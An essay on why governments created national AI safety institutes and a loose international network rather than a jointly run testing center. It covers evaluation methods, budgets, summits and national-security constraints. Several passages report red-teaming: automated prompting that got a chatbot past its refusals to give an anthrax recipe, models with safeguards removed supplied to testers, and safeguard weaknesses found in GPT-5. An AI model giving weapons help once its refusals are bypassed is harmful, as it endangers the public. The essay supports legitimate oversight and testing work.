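# Why governments chose national AI safety institutes over a jointly funded international testing center

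## What did governments build, and what would a joint testing center be?

An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities and advises its government on the risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and Australia followed with their own, and the European Union assigned this work to its AI Office. In November 2024 these bodies and Kenya formed a loose international network, in which they compare methods and occasionally run trial tests side by side. No group of governments has built a testing center that its members jointly fund and run, even though they all face the same models from a small number of companies, most of them American.

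Five factors could explain that choice: the costs and benefits to each country, national security, United States policy, the preferences of AI developers, and the immaturity of testing as a science. Judging between them requires some knowledge of how the testing works and what governments set up.

### How governments test frontier models

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as recent versions of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. The boundary is vague and shifts as models improve. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists "frontier" among the terms that governments had not agreed how to define. The EU's AI Act uses a computing threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) instead.

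An evaluation, or test, is a structured way of finding out what an AI model can do or tends to do. The easiest kind to repeat at scale is automated testing, in which a program gives the model questions or tasks and grades the replies using an answer key or a second model. *Best Practice* (2026), published by the institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out the steps for such tests. The evaluator first decides the purpose, such as judging how far a model could help with cyberattacks, then defines the ability precisely and checks that the test items measure it. If every strong model scores near the top, the test can no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators keep some test sets private because scores come out too high when the questions have leaked into a model's training data.

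A model can also score poorly because the tester used it badly. Evaluators therefore try different prompts and settings until the model performs about as well as it can, a process called capability elicitation. Without it, a test may miss abilities that a more patient user would find.

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers can learn little about these from question sets alone, and the network's guidance does not cover several of the most important methods. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards and try to make it do what its developer trained it to refuse. In agentic evaluations, the model uses software tools to work through long tasks. Human uplift studies compare how well people carry out a task with the model's help and with, for example, only an internet search.

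The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four experts at the British institute trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, but after the experts used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it listed the materials and equipment and gave a recipe. The institute has also tested models' hacking ability with a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster.

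Tests like these need access to the model, a sandbox (a closed computer environment where the model can't do real damage), a lot of computing power, and specialists who understand both AI and the weapon or attack in question. Often they also need a version of the model that is never released to the public. A model that refuses questions about pathogens may still be able to give detailed answers, and a tester who sees only refusals can't tell whether it would help a criminal who got around the safeguards. For this reason, developers may give the American institute models with reduced or removed safeguards, as Digital Policy Alert noted in *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The institute then holds a more dangerous model than the one available to the public.

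Governments want test results before a model's release, when the developer can still repair a safeguard, postpone the launch or restrict who gets the model. Xander Davies, who leads the British red team, told The New York Times that developers try to fix what the team finds and then report back. After release, developers have fewer options, especially with an open-weight model, because nobody can recall the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once people have downloaded them. Early results also give a government time to prepare its own defences. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The British institute had access, and its findings came out six days after the announcement.

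Testing by outsiders before a model's release is also a check on the developer. Companies test their own models, but they have a commercial interest in the results. Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the British institute, told the same newspaper that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework."

### The national institutes

The British institute does more of this work publicly than any other. It opened as the AI Safety Institute and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. It is a research organisation inside the science and technology ministry, and its website lists more than 100 technical staff, funding of £66 million a year, priority use of public supercomputers and access to leading models before their release. Its director, Adam Beaumont, writes in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that it had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. It also gives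 away its testing software, the best known of which is the Inspect toolkit.

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay one, and The New York Times found that its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained. It gets access to models for testing through bilateral agreements, which are voluntary arrangements between one developer and one government body.

The American institute works on the same basis. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) by the Commerce Department in June 2025. NIST's website now uses a newer name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, but most of the record uses CAISI. CAISI makes voluntary agreements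 with developers and runs unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its agreements on testing before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). NIST said at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that had never been released to the public (Knowledge Hub Media, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*).

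Unlike AISI, which advises developers, the EU's AI Office enforces a law, the AI Act. A developer who shows it a model is therefore dealing with an authority that can investigate infringements. CSIS found the office to be the only member of the network with a regulatory role. The think tank CFG said in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute", since the European Commission had designed it for the AI Act and then assigned it an institute's duties. CFG wrote this in 2024, when the office was a few months old and had yet to hire a head for its safety unit, but the office still has both roles.

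Most of the remaining institutes do research, write guidance or coordinate the work of others. Japan's is part of the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency and has focused on how to design and carry out evaluations. Singapore's grew out of a research center at Nanyang Technological University. The country also has an open testing toolkit, Moonshot, and the government's media development authority has worked with Anthropic on red-teaming in several languages. South Korea placed its institute in a state electronics research organization. Canada's is in the federal innovation ministry and works with CIFAR, a research funder, according to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute*. France created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025, and Australia announced one that November. Kenya had not said by late 2024 whether it would found an institute.

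These differences matter for any plan to pool the work. In 2024 the British and American institutes had by far the closest relations with developers. The gap remained two years later, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for testing.

### The Network

The institutes' network began at an AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, where ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). The short statement lists steps that cooperation "may include", among them the joint creation of evaluations and "the establishment of shared technical resources". No later founding text comes closer to the idea of a common facility.

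The network launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, and membership has not changed since. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, take part only through the EU. China and India have similar bodies but are not members.

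In their mission statement the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described it as "a forum that brings together technical expertise from around the world". They named four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI
- common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint testing exercises and the sharing of results from domestic evaluations
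- shared approaches to guidance, such as how to interpret test results
- the inclusion of countries at all levels of development

Every item is worded as a plan or an intention, and most include "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could share nothing without breaking a promise.

The United States chaired the Network at first. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members adopted its present name, International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025). The Network has tended to meet alongside other events, such as the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS in San Diego and ICML in Seoul in July 2026.

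Most of what it produces is advice on method. After San Diego, the members published a list of points they agreed on, which appears in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026). They agreed that evaluators should state what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, give estimates of uncertainty, and check how a model behaves in different languages. They did not agree on which information evaluators should share with one another and which to withhold.

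The Seoul meeting produced the first full guidance document, which covers automated evaluations of language models and is meant for outside testers working for businesses and governments. Several members have added papers of their own, and the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three of them. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models alone, and France's wrote about what to test first when money and time are short. The Canadian institute argued for as much openness as possible, but would withhold the material that matters most for dangerous capabilities: data sets on chemical, biological and cyber risks, and successful methods of breaking safeguards.

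The Network has also held joint testing exercises, in which several members run agreed tests on the same model and compare results. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, which the members presented at the launch. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), they tested general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model made things up when it should have stuck to a given text, none of which is a dangerous capability. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download its weights, so the testers needed no developer's permission and learned nothing that had to stay secret.

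The launch announcement included more than $11 million in new funding for research on synthetic content, such as faked images and fraud. The total combined separate pledges by the United States, Australia and South Korea, two American foundations, and a fund set up by AI developers and philanthropists. The money was never pooled, and each funder kept control of its own share.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) observed that the Network also had no secretariat or dedicated funding at its launch. The British and American institutes organised the meetings, and their governments paid for them. The paper considered the Network more a gathering of entities than an entity. The Network had no rules for admitting members or making decisions. CSIS described the arrangement as leadership among equals, with consensus or opting in as the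 default. Since then, the members have added a coordinator and a body of guidance, but they have announced no common budget, testing staff or facility.

The institutes also have no common access to unreleased models. Adan and colleagues wanted a stronger Network but advised against seeking shared access for now, citing secrecy and developers' likely preferences. Each institute brings to the Network whatever access it has secured at home, along with its own government's aims. NIST wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI would use the Network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests".

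### What would make a center joint

A joint testing center is, so far, hypothetical. The term can stand for almost any kind of cooperation unless one pins it down, and five features do so:

1. Common money: several states pay into one budget, which covers the facility and its computing power.
2. Common staff: the center employs its own evaluators, who answer to it and not to a home ministry.
3. Its own model access: developers give models to the center itself, by agreement or under law.
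4. Common governance: the member states decide together what the center tests and by what rules.
5. Results for all: every member receives the findings, including the sensitive ones.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, shows that states can run a scientific institution roughly this way. European governments jointly fund it and govern it through a council, and it employs its own staff. CFG had this precedent in mind when it suggested that a "CERN for AI" might do the risk assessment that fit awkwardly with the AI Office's work as a regulator. But CERN builds the machines it studies with, whereas a testing center would depend on private companies for the AI systems it tests, so CERN has no equivalent of the third feature.

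Several looser arrangements fall short of the definition. If AISI tested every model and sent its findings to all the other members, Britain would still pay for the work, hire the staff and make the decisions. Under mutual recognition, members would accept one another's test results, which would spare developers from repeating the same test in ten places but leave each institute as it is. A secretariat would come closer, since it could have shared funding and a few shared employees. *Safer together*, by the research organisation The Future Society, compares a secretariat that rotates among the members, one with a permanent seat in a single country, and one inside a body such as the UN or the OECD. All three would coordinate the institutes' work, for example by aligning research agendas and standardising evaluations, but the institutes would still do the testing.

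| Feature | Joint testing center | The Network at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Common money | One budget for testing, with a facility | No common budget; each member pays for its own work |
| Common staff | Evaluators whom the center employs | None; Britain coordinates |
| Own model access | Developers supply models to the center | None; developers deal with single governments |
| Common governance | Members jointly decide what to test | Agreement on methods; each institute chooses its own tests |
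| Results for all members | Every member receives full findings | Shared methods, and findings where a member sees fit |

A center's other features depend on its access to unreleased models. Without that access, a center with money and staff could test only what the public already has. Even a single government's access is insecure. In 2026 the Trump administration asked American developers not to give Britain's AISI new models before release. It later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which relayed a report in the Telegraph.

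Governments have moved furthest on sharing results. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including four members of the Network, signed a declaration in Paris with nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. In the Dutch government's text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and results. The developers also promise to support independent evaluation, but only in ways "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which are largely the bilateral agreements. The repository would help countries learn how to test a model, but they could not use it to find out whether a particular unreleased model can help someone build a weapon, because that finding is sensitive almost by definition.

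Governments share sensitive findings within smaller groups than the Network. Britain and Canada, both founding members of the Network, renewed a bilateral partnership in October 2026. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will pass sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. They have so far agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

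## Why did governments start with national institutes in 2023 and 2024?

As far as the public record shows, governments never formally considered a joint testing center in 2023 or 2024. No proposal for one appears in the documents from the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, or in the Seoul statement of May 2024, though diplomats may have discussed the idea in private. Governments decided separately to set up national institutes, which was quick and fairly cheap, and then agreed to link them. They drew up no official objections to a joint center, so their reasons have to be inferred from what made national institutes easy to found and worth having.

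### What scholars proposed in 2023

International bodies for AI were a popular subject that year. In July, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, described four that states might create. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as universities, and it took each model from existing organisations:

- A Commission on Frontier AI would build expert agreement on risks and opportunities, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate.
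- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The International Civil Aviation Organization does similar work for air travel.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative would spread access to advanced AI through a public-private partnership, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and advanced models for safety research, on the pattern of CERN.

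Ho and colleagues did not propose a separate institution for testing. They treated audits and evaluations as part of monitoring compliance, which the Governance Organization might take up once there were rules to comply with. The AI Safety Project looks more like a joint testing center, since it would have shared researchers, computing power and models, but its purpose was to find technical ways of making AI safer. Ho and colleagues expected it to have trouble getting access to models, and they doubted that it was worth drawing safety researchers away from the companies. A testing center would face the same two problems.

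A few weeks later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) described one design in detail. An International AI Organization would certify states, rather than companies or individual models, by checking whether each country's own oversight of AI met an international minimum. Other states could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, which would give countries a reason to join. National regulators would enforce the standards and deal with local companies. Trager and colleagues preferred this to international inspections partly because states with leading developers would worry less about their technology spreading.

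The design had one pooled element, an optional service in which the organisation would monitor companies directly for states that lacked the means to do so. Trager and colleagues also recommended that states build up their own regulatory capacity. National bodies were therefore part of their plan, and founding one in 2023 was consistent with it.

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, October 2023) made the proposal closest to joint testing. They argued that there were too few kinds of evaluator, and that evaluators worked on the wrong things and did not share what they knew. Their consortium would bring AI developers and outside evaluators together, decide which evaluations mattered most, and delegate the work to accredited members. But its members would be companies and testing organisations, and it would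 have no common facility funded by states.

The three papers available before the summit contained good arguments for common standards, but none included a plan for a center that several governments would fund, staff and supply with models.

### What the summits decided

The British government circulated a draft of the summit's declaration in mid-October. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that the draft called for tools for safety testing and "relevant public sector capability". The European Commission was pressing for a process of international collaboration on frontier AI safety, a much vaguer proposal than creating an institution.

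On 26 October 2023, a week before the AI summit, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would found the world's first AI safety institute "right here in the UK" (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023). *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023), published the same day by the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, predicted that neither the summit nor the new institute would deliver an international regulatory framework, but considered both useful first steps.

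The summit's first day was mostly roundtables. According to the chairs' notes in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), participants in the session on national policy wanted governments to build capacity, which "may include shared resources and standards". They also thought it was unclear what work the British and American institutes would take on. Participants in the session on international policy named a coordinated approach to evaluating frontier models as one of three priorities for the next twelve months. A common facility appears neither in the chairs' notes nor in the UK government's notes on the ministers' roundtables the next day.

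The decision on testing came on 2 November in a smaller session. Ten countries and the EU, the same group that later signed in Seoul, took part along with the leading developers. Under the terms in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), each government would make sure that outsiders tested the frontier models developed in its own country. Governments planned to invest in public testing capacity "depending on their circumstances". They would share results with the countries where a model was going on sale, if they could do so safely. Britain offered to help other countries "develop their own capability".

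The participants thus divided the work by the developer's home country. Read literally, the text gave most of the work to the United States, where most of the attending companies had their headquarters. But it also allowed other governments to protect their own citizens, and Britain relied on this when it began testing American models.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) contains the strongest sign that nobody raised a joint center. It lists eight more ambitious subjects that participants wanted to return to at later summits, including whether developers should have to prove a model safe before release, whether governments should test models early in training, and whether AI in critical infrastructure needed an infallible off-switch. A jointly run testing center would have been a modest idea by comparison, but it is not on the list. However,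 the summary was written by the host government, which had just launched its own institute and had little reason to publicize an alternative.

The Seoul signatories attached no money or plan to the "shared technical resources" that their statement mentions.

### How the national institutes came first

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that the government assembled in the spring of 2023. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who later represented Sunak in the summit preparations, helped to design it. According to TIME, he modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce, which Britain had set up during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April with about £100 million, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety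 Institute in November. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the institute needed only a ministerial decision, not an act of Parliament.

Speed was a large part of the appeal. Clifford explained the timing six days after the summit, at a parliamentary hearing transcribed in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, and not even their makers could predict what those models would be able to do. The institute's first milestone was to have its tests ready in time for those releases. Its staff had already presented early findings at the summit, though outside scientists had not reviewed most of them.

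Clifford also told the committee that Britain did not want to leave its planned report on the science of AI safety to a new United Nations body because such things "traditionally take a long time". He was not discussing testing, but the same reasoning applies to a joint testing center. Before it can open, its members have to agree how much each will pay, which country will host it, whether the largest contributor gets more votes, and under what law foreign staff may hold a company's unreleased model. A single ministry can settle the equivalent questions for its own institute in a few meetings. Trager and colleagues wanted to move quickly, but they still allowed six months after a summit for states to agree on the structure of their organization alone, and treated the standards as a separate task.

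Choosing members for a joint center would also have been awkward. China took part in much of the summit, but Britain had decided early on to exclude China from the session on testing. Clifford described the tests as "quite intrusive" and suited to countries with shared values and a history of security cooperation. That ruled out a center for all 28 countries at Bletchley, though not one for allies.

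The British had international ambitions for their institute. In July 2023, Ho and colleagues thought the taskforce might develop into a multilateral research effort. The UK government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, called the institute a "global hub" and named the United States and Singapore as partners. But the institute belonged to a British ministry. Other countries could work with it but had no share in its budget and no vote on what it tested.

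The United States did not want to be a junior partner in another country's hub. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, its commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced an American institute. She told the delegates that countries had to cooperate on global problems, but that "we will compete as nations". In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), the political scientist Anand Menon said that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". But a British official told Bloomberg that Washington had informed London of its plan months before and that the two had agreed on the timing. If so, both governments were preparing their own institutes well before the summit, and a joint center would have required at least one of them to drop its plan.

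The American institute also had domestic work. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) recounts that days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their training runs and safety tests to the federal government. Vice President Kamala Harris said the institute would write technical guidance for American regulators on topics such as labelling AI-generated content and algorithmic discrimination. An international center could hardly have taken instructions from the White House on such work.

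Other governments then had a model to copy. Japan founded its institute in February 2024, and Canada announced money for one in April. The EU had its AI Office from early 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing research center in May. When leaders met in Seoul that month, linking these bodies required no treaty, common budget or closures. A joint center would have required ministers to hand over institutes they had announced only months before.

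### What a government gets from its own institute

Emran Mian, the official responsible for digital technologies at Britain's science ministry, gave the committee three reasons for founding AISI. He said that companies were under commercial pressure to release models quickly, that they should not be the only judges of their own products, and that the science of evaluation was so young that it needed public money. These are good reasons for public testing, but a joint center would also address them, so the case for a national body rests on other benefits.

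One advantage of a national institute is that it can give advice on demand. Staff who work for a minister can set aside other work to examine a particular model before a particular decision, and they can answer in confidence. *What should the UK's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce do?* (2023), an essay on the website of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, lists examples of this work. The taskforce could check companies' claims by putting its own questions to their models, run freely available models on its own computers to look for serious misuse, and help the government judge a new model before release. In Mian's more local example, the institute might study whether AI in financial decision-making adds to the risk of a crisis and pass the results to British regulators. A joint center would receive requests like these from all its members and would have to decide which to handle first.

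A second benefit of a national institute is that it gives the government staff who understand the technology. Clifford told TIME that governments had procedures for talking to one another but until recently none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. The new institutes could recruit people whom a ministry would normally struggle to attract. The American one hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, another prominent safety researcher. Araujo and colleagues credit this partly to the institutes' technical focus, small size and few bureaucratic procedures. They also think government status helped the institutes get voluntary cooperation from developers, who might expect tougher enforcement if they refused. A country that sent its best people to a center abroad would still get their reports, but it would not have them in its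 own discussions every day.

National staff also give a country more influence on standards. Within nine months of its announcement, the American institute had published draft guidance on how developers should manage the risk of misuse, and NIST had published a plan for engaging with other countries on AI standards. Governments that bring a draft to a negotiation, along with engineers who can defend it, tend to get more of what they want than governments that only vote. Mian similarly observed that hosting the first summit had let Britain set "a lot of the tram lines" for the next ones.

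Britain also hoped for industrial benefits. The press release of April 2023 presented the £100 million as money to help the country "build and adopt" the next generation of safe AI, and the AI Now Institute, an American research group, cites it in a discussion of "sovereign capabilities" in language models. Shortly before the summit, Clifford wrote that Britain's leadership on safety was already attracting talent and investment from the top AI companies. He was promoting the summit, and it is hard to know how much of that investment would have come anyway. The motive is easy to understand, because Britain could lead in testing even though its AI industry had attracted only $4.4 billion of investment in the previous year, less than a tenth of the American figure, according to Bloomberg.

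A government can get advice, expertise and a voice in standards from a modest team that understands the results of tests done elsewhere, without owning a full testing facility. These benefits explain why each government wants some national body, but they would not explain several governments paying for the same expensive tests, which for the most part has not happened.

### How much would a joint center save?

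The usual argument for pooling is that ten countries should not each build the same thing. A simple calculation shows when that argument works. Suppose n governments each need a team of advisers, which costs a per year, and a full testing facility, which costs F. Separate institutes then cost n(F + a). With a joint center there is one facility, every government keeps its advisers, and the members pay an extra amount c for coordination, such as a governing council and secure links between countries. The total is F + na + c. Subtracting it from the cost of separate institutes gives the saving:

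(n − 1)F − c

The saving from a joint center depends on how many facilities it replaces and on the cost of coordination. The cost of advisers doesn't affect the saving, because governments pay for them either way.

Published budgets indicate roughly how large F is, although they cover different periods and purposes. Most of the figures below come from Araujo and colleagues.

| Institute | Funding reported in 2023 or 2024 | What it covers |
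|---|---|---|
| Britain | £100 million | Two financial years, with a promise to continue at that level until 2030 |
| United States | $10 million | 2024/25 |
| Canada | C$50 million | Announced in April 2024 for a new institute |
| Singapore | $37 million | Setting up the research center in 2022 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Setting up the office, which is also a regulator |

For Britain, Araujo and colleagues list £100 million "until 2030", which would be about £15 million a year. But Mian told the committee that the £100 million covered the then-current financial year and the next, or roughly £50 million a year. That fits better with the £66 million a year that AISI now reports.

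In a hypothetical example, £45 million of Britain's £50 million a year pays for the facility and £5 million pays for advice. There are ten members, and coordination costs £10 million. The £50 million total is based on a real budget, but the split and the coordination cost are invented.

| Governments that would otherwise run full testing | Separate institutes | With a joint center | Saving per year |
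|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £500 million | £105 million | £395 million |
| 2 | £140 million | £105 million | £35 million |
| 1 | £95 million | £105 million | −£10 million |

The situation in 2024 was much closer to the bottom two rows than to the top row, which is the case that advocates of pooling have in mind. Araujo and colleagues found that only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations. The United States had detailed plans. Japan had announced that its institute would do no research and development, and it intended to use its partners' tests. Araujo and colleagues thought that the EU and Canada were also unlikely to work at the frontier except through partnerships with Britain and the United States.

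Even the middle row overstates the savings from merging, because it assumes that the second facility costs as much as the British one. The entire American budget was $10 million (about £8 million), though that figure may leave out help from other federal agencies. That budget is less than the assumed cost of coordination, so on these numbers merging the two would have cost slightly more than running them separately.

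A joint center would still give the other eight governments full findings on unreleased models, which they lacked. But they were not already paying for frontier tests, so pooling would add an expense instead of saving them money, and some of them could hope to learn the main results from Britain for free.

A member that covers a share s of the center's common costs saves F − s(F + c), so the largest contributor saves the least. If all ten members would otherwise build their own facilities, one that paid 40 per cent of the center's £55 million would save £23 million a year, while each of the other nine, splitting the rest equally, would save about £41 million.

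If Britain were the only one with a facility, it would gain from a joint center only if the others paid a substantial part of the bill. With an 80 per cent share, it would pay £44 million a year instead of £45 million. To save that £1 million, it would give up sole control over what to test, whom to hire and who sees the results, and perhaps hold one vote in ten. With a share above about 82 per cent, it would also pay more than it would alone. An equal split would save Britain far more, but the other nine would then each have to find £5.5 million a year for work they had so far done without.

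### Did the early institutes make pooling harder?

Starting with national institutes arguably made a joint center harder to create later. If countries keep the facilities they have built, a joint center would add to their spending without replacing any of it, by the full £55 million in the illustration. The existing institutes have also hired many of the few people who can do the work. Their governments have come to like the attention, and a government that others come to for help has a reason to keep its institute under its own name. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that after AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from it.

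Africa offers a partial comparison. Kenya is the only African member of the Network, and most African countries have no institute to protect, so a joint one seems the natural choice. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute that would do research and testing and serve as a hub for the continent. So far it is only a proposal, and the lack of national institutes has not led to a joint one.

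Other scholars see national bodies as a step toward an international one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats domestic rules and the Network as preparation for an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and the organisation Trager and colleagues proposed also relies on national regulators. This view has some merit, because in 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies knew how to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities, and a joint center would have had few people to hire and few methods to use. The national institutes have since trained people to do this work and written the tests.

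But cooperation has not grown in that direction by itself. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) counts three published joint testing exercises by the Network, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, and finds none after that.

The early national institutes are unlikely to have crowded out a joint center, since no government was proposing one in 2024. Without AISI and its American counterpart, there would likely have been less public testing of any kind that year. The early start probably did make it harder for governments to pool their testing later.

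This obstacle is real but fairly minor. Governments will still want their own advisers, but they could keep them alongside a joint center. The financial case is weak but could improve if testing became much more expensive or if several more governments paid for full facilities. If F rose to £200 million a year and two governments were paying it, the same formula would give a saving of £190 million.

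The institutes are also easy to reshape. Ministers founded the British institute without legislation, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two changes to its mandate in its first 15 months. Ministers could move its testers into a joint center almost as easily, but they would need the developers' consent to transfer its access to unreleased models and the security services' consent to transfer its classified knowledge of weapons.

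## Why does national security keep testing inside each country?

Testing a model for the most serious dangers involves four kinds of secrets. The testers have to know what would help someone build a weapon, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. The results show what an attacker could do. Foreign spies would like to steal the unreleased model. And when a model finds a flaw in widely used software, a government can exploit the flaw to break into a rival's network or fix it to protect its own.

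Each of these gives a government a reason to test at home with its own staff. But plenty of testing can be done without secret information, so national security can explain only part of the choice.

### Checking answers about weapons

Suppose a chatbot gives detailed instructions for making part of a nuclear weapon, and someone has to check whether they would work. A physicist without a security clearance can check the steps that are in textbooks, but governments have tried to keep the hardest ones out. The people who can check the whole answer work in weapons laboratories, and the information they check it against is secret. Often the test questions are secret too, because a good question reveals which problems a bomb-maker has to solve.

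The American institute dealt with this by bringing in the agencies that hold the secrets. On 20 November 2024, the day the Network's first meeting opened in San Francisco, it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first participants: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts foreign communications; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to lend the taskforce experts and equipment, develop tests, and carry out risk assessments and red-teaming together. The subjects they test include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and conventional military capabilities. By May 2026 more than ten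 agencies were taking part. NIST wrote that month that their staff can join CAISI's evaluations and that CAISI's agreements with developers allow testing in classified environments.

The United States therefore pools its testing among its own agencies. The joint exercise the Network presented at its San Francisco meeting covered only general knowledge, languages and accuracy. NIST never described this split as deliberate, and a new group of institutes would probably have started with easy subjects anyway. Still, the weapons experts were in TRAINS, and the Network had no equivalent.

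Joint testing for nuclear weapons risks also raises a legal difficulty. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France may not help other countries acquire nuclear weapons, and the Network's six other member states have promised not to acquire them. It would be hard to reconcile that treaty with a center where Japanese, Kenyan and Canadian employees graded AI models' answers about bomb design.

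Expertise in biology and hacking is less exclusive to governments, since universities and companies employ many of the experts. Governments still have an advantage because they know about past weapons programmes and what terrorists have tried. An opinion piece for CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that national institutes are useful partly because they have national security information that AI companies lack.

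Britain moved its institute closer to the security services in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name was meant to show a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle (2025) gave Parliament the same reasons ten days later. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which does research for the military, and with the National Cyber Security Centre. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office.

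The change was smaller than it sounded. Kyle said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The renaming came more than a year after Britain chose a national institute, so it can't explain that choice, but it is better evidence of why the institute would be hard to merge into an international body now. The institute's testers depend on defence and intelligence colleagues who could not join them at a center with foreign managers, or at least could not bring their files.

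### The American order of June 2026

Test results can be as sensitive as the knowledge behind them. According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-5 that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before release. Before those fixes, a list of the weaknesses would have shown people how to misuse the model. Criminals could learn which model to try even from a short finding that a model can do something dangerous.

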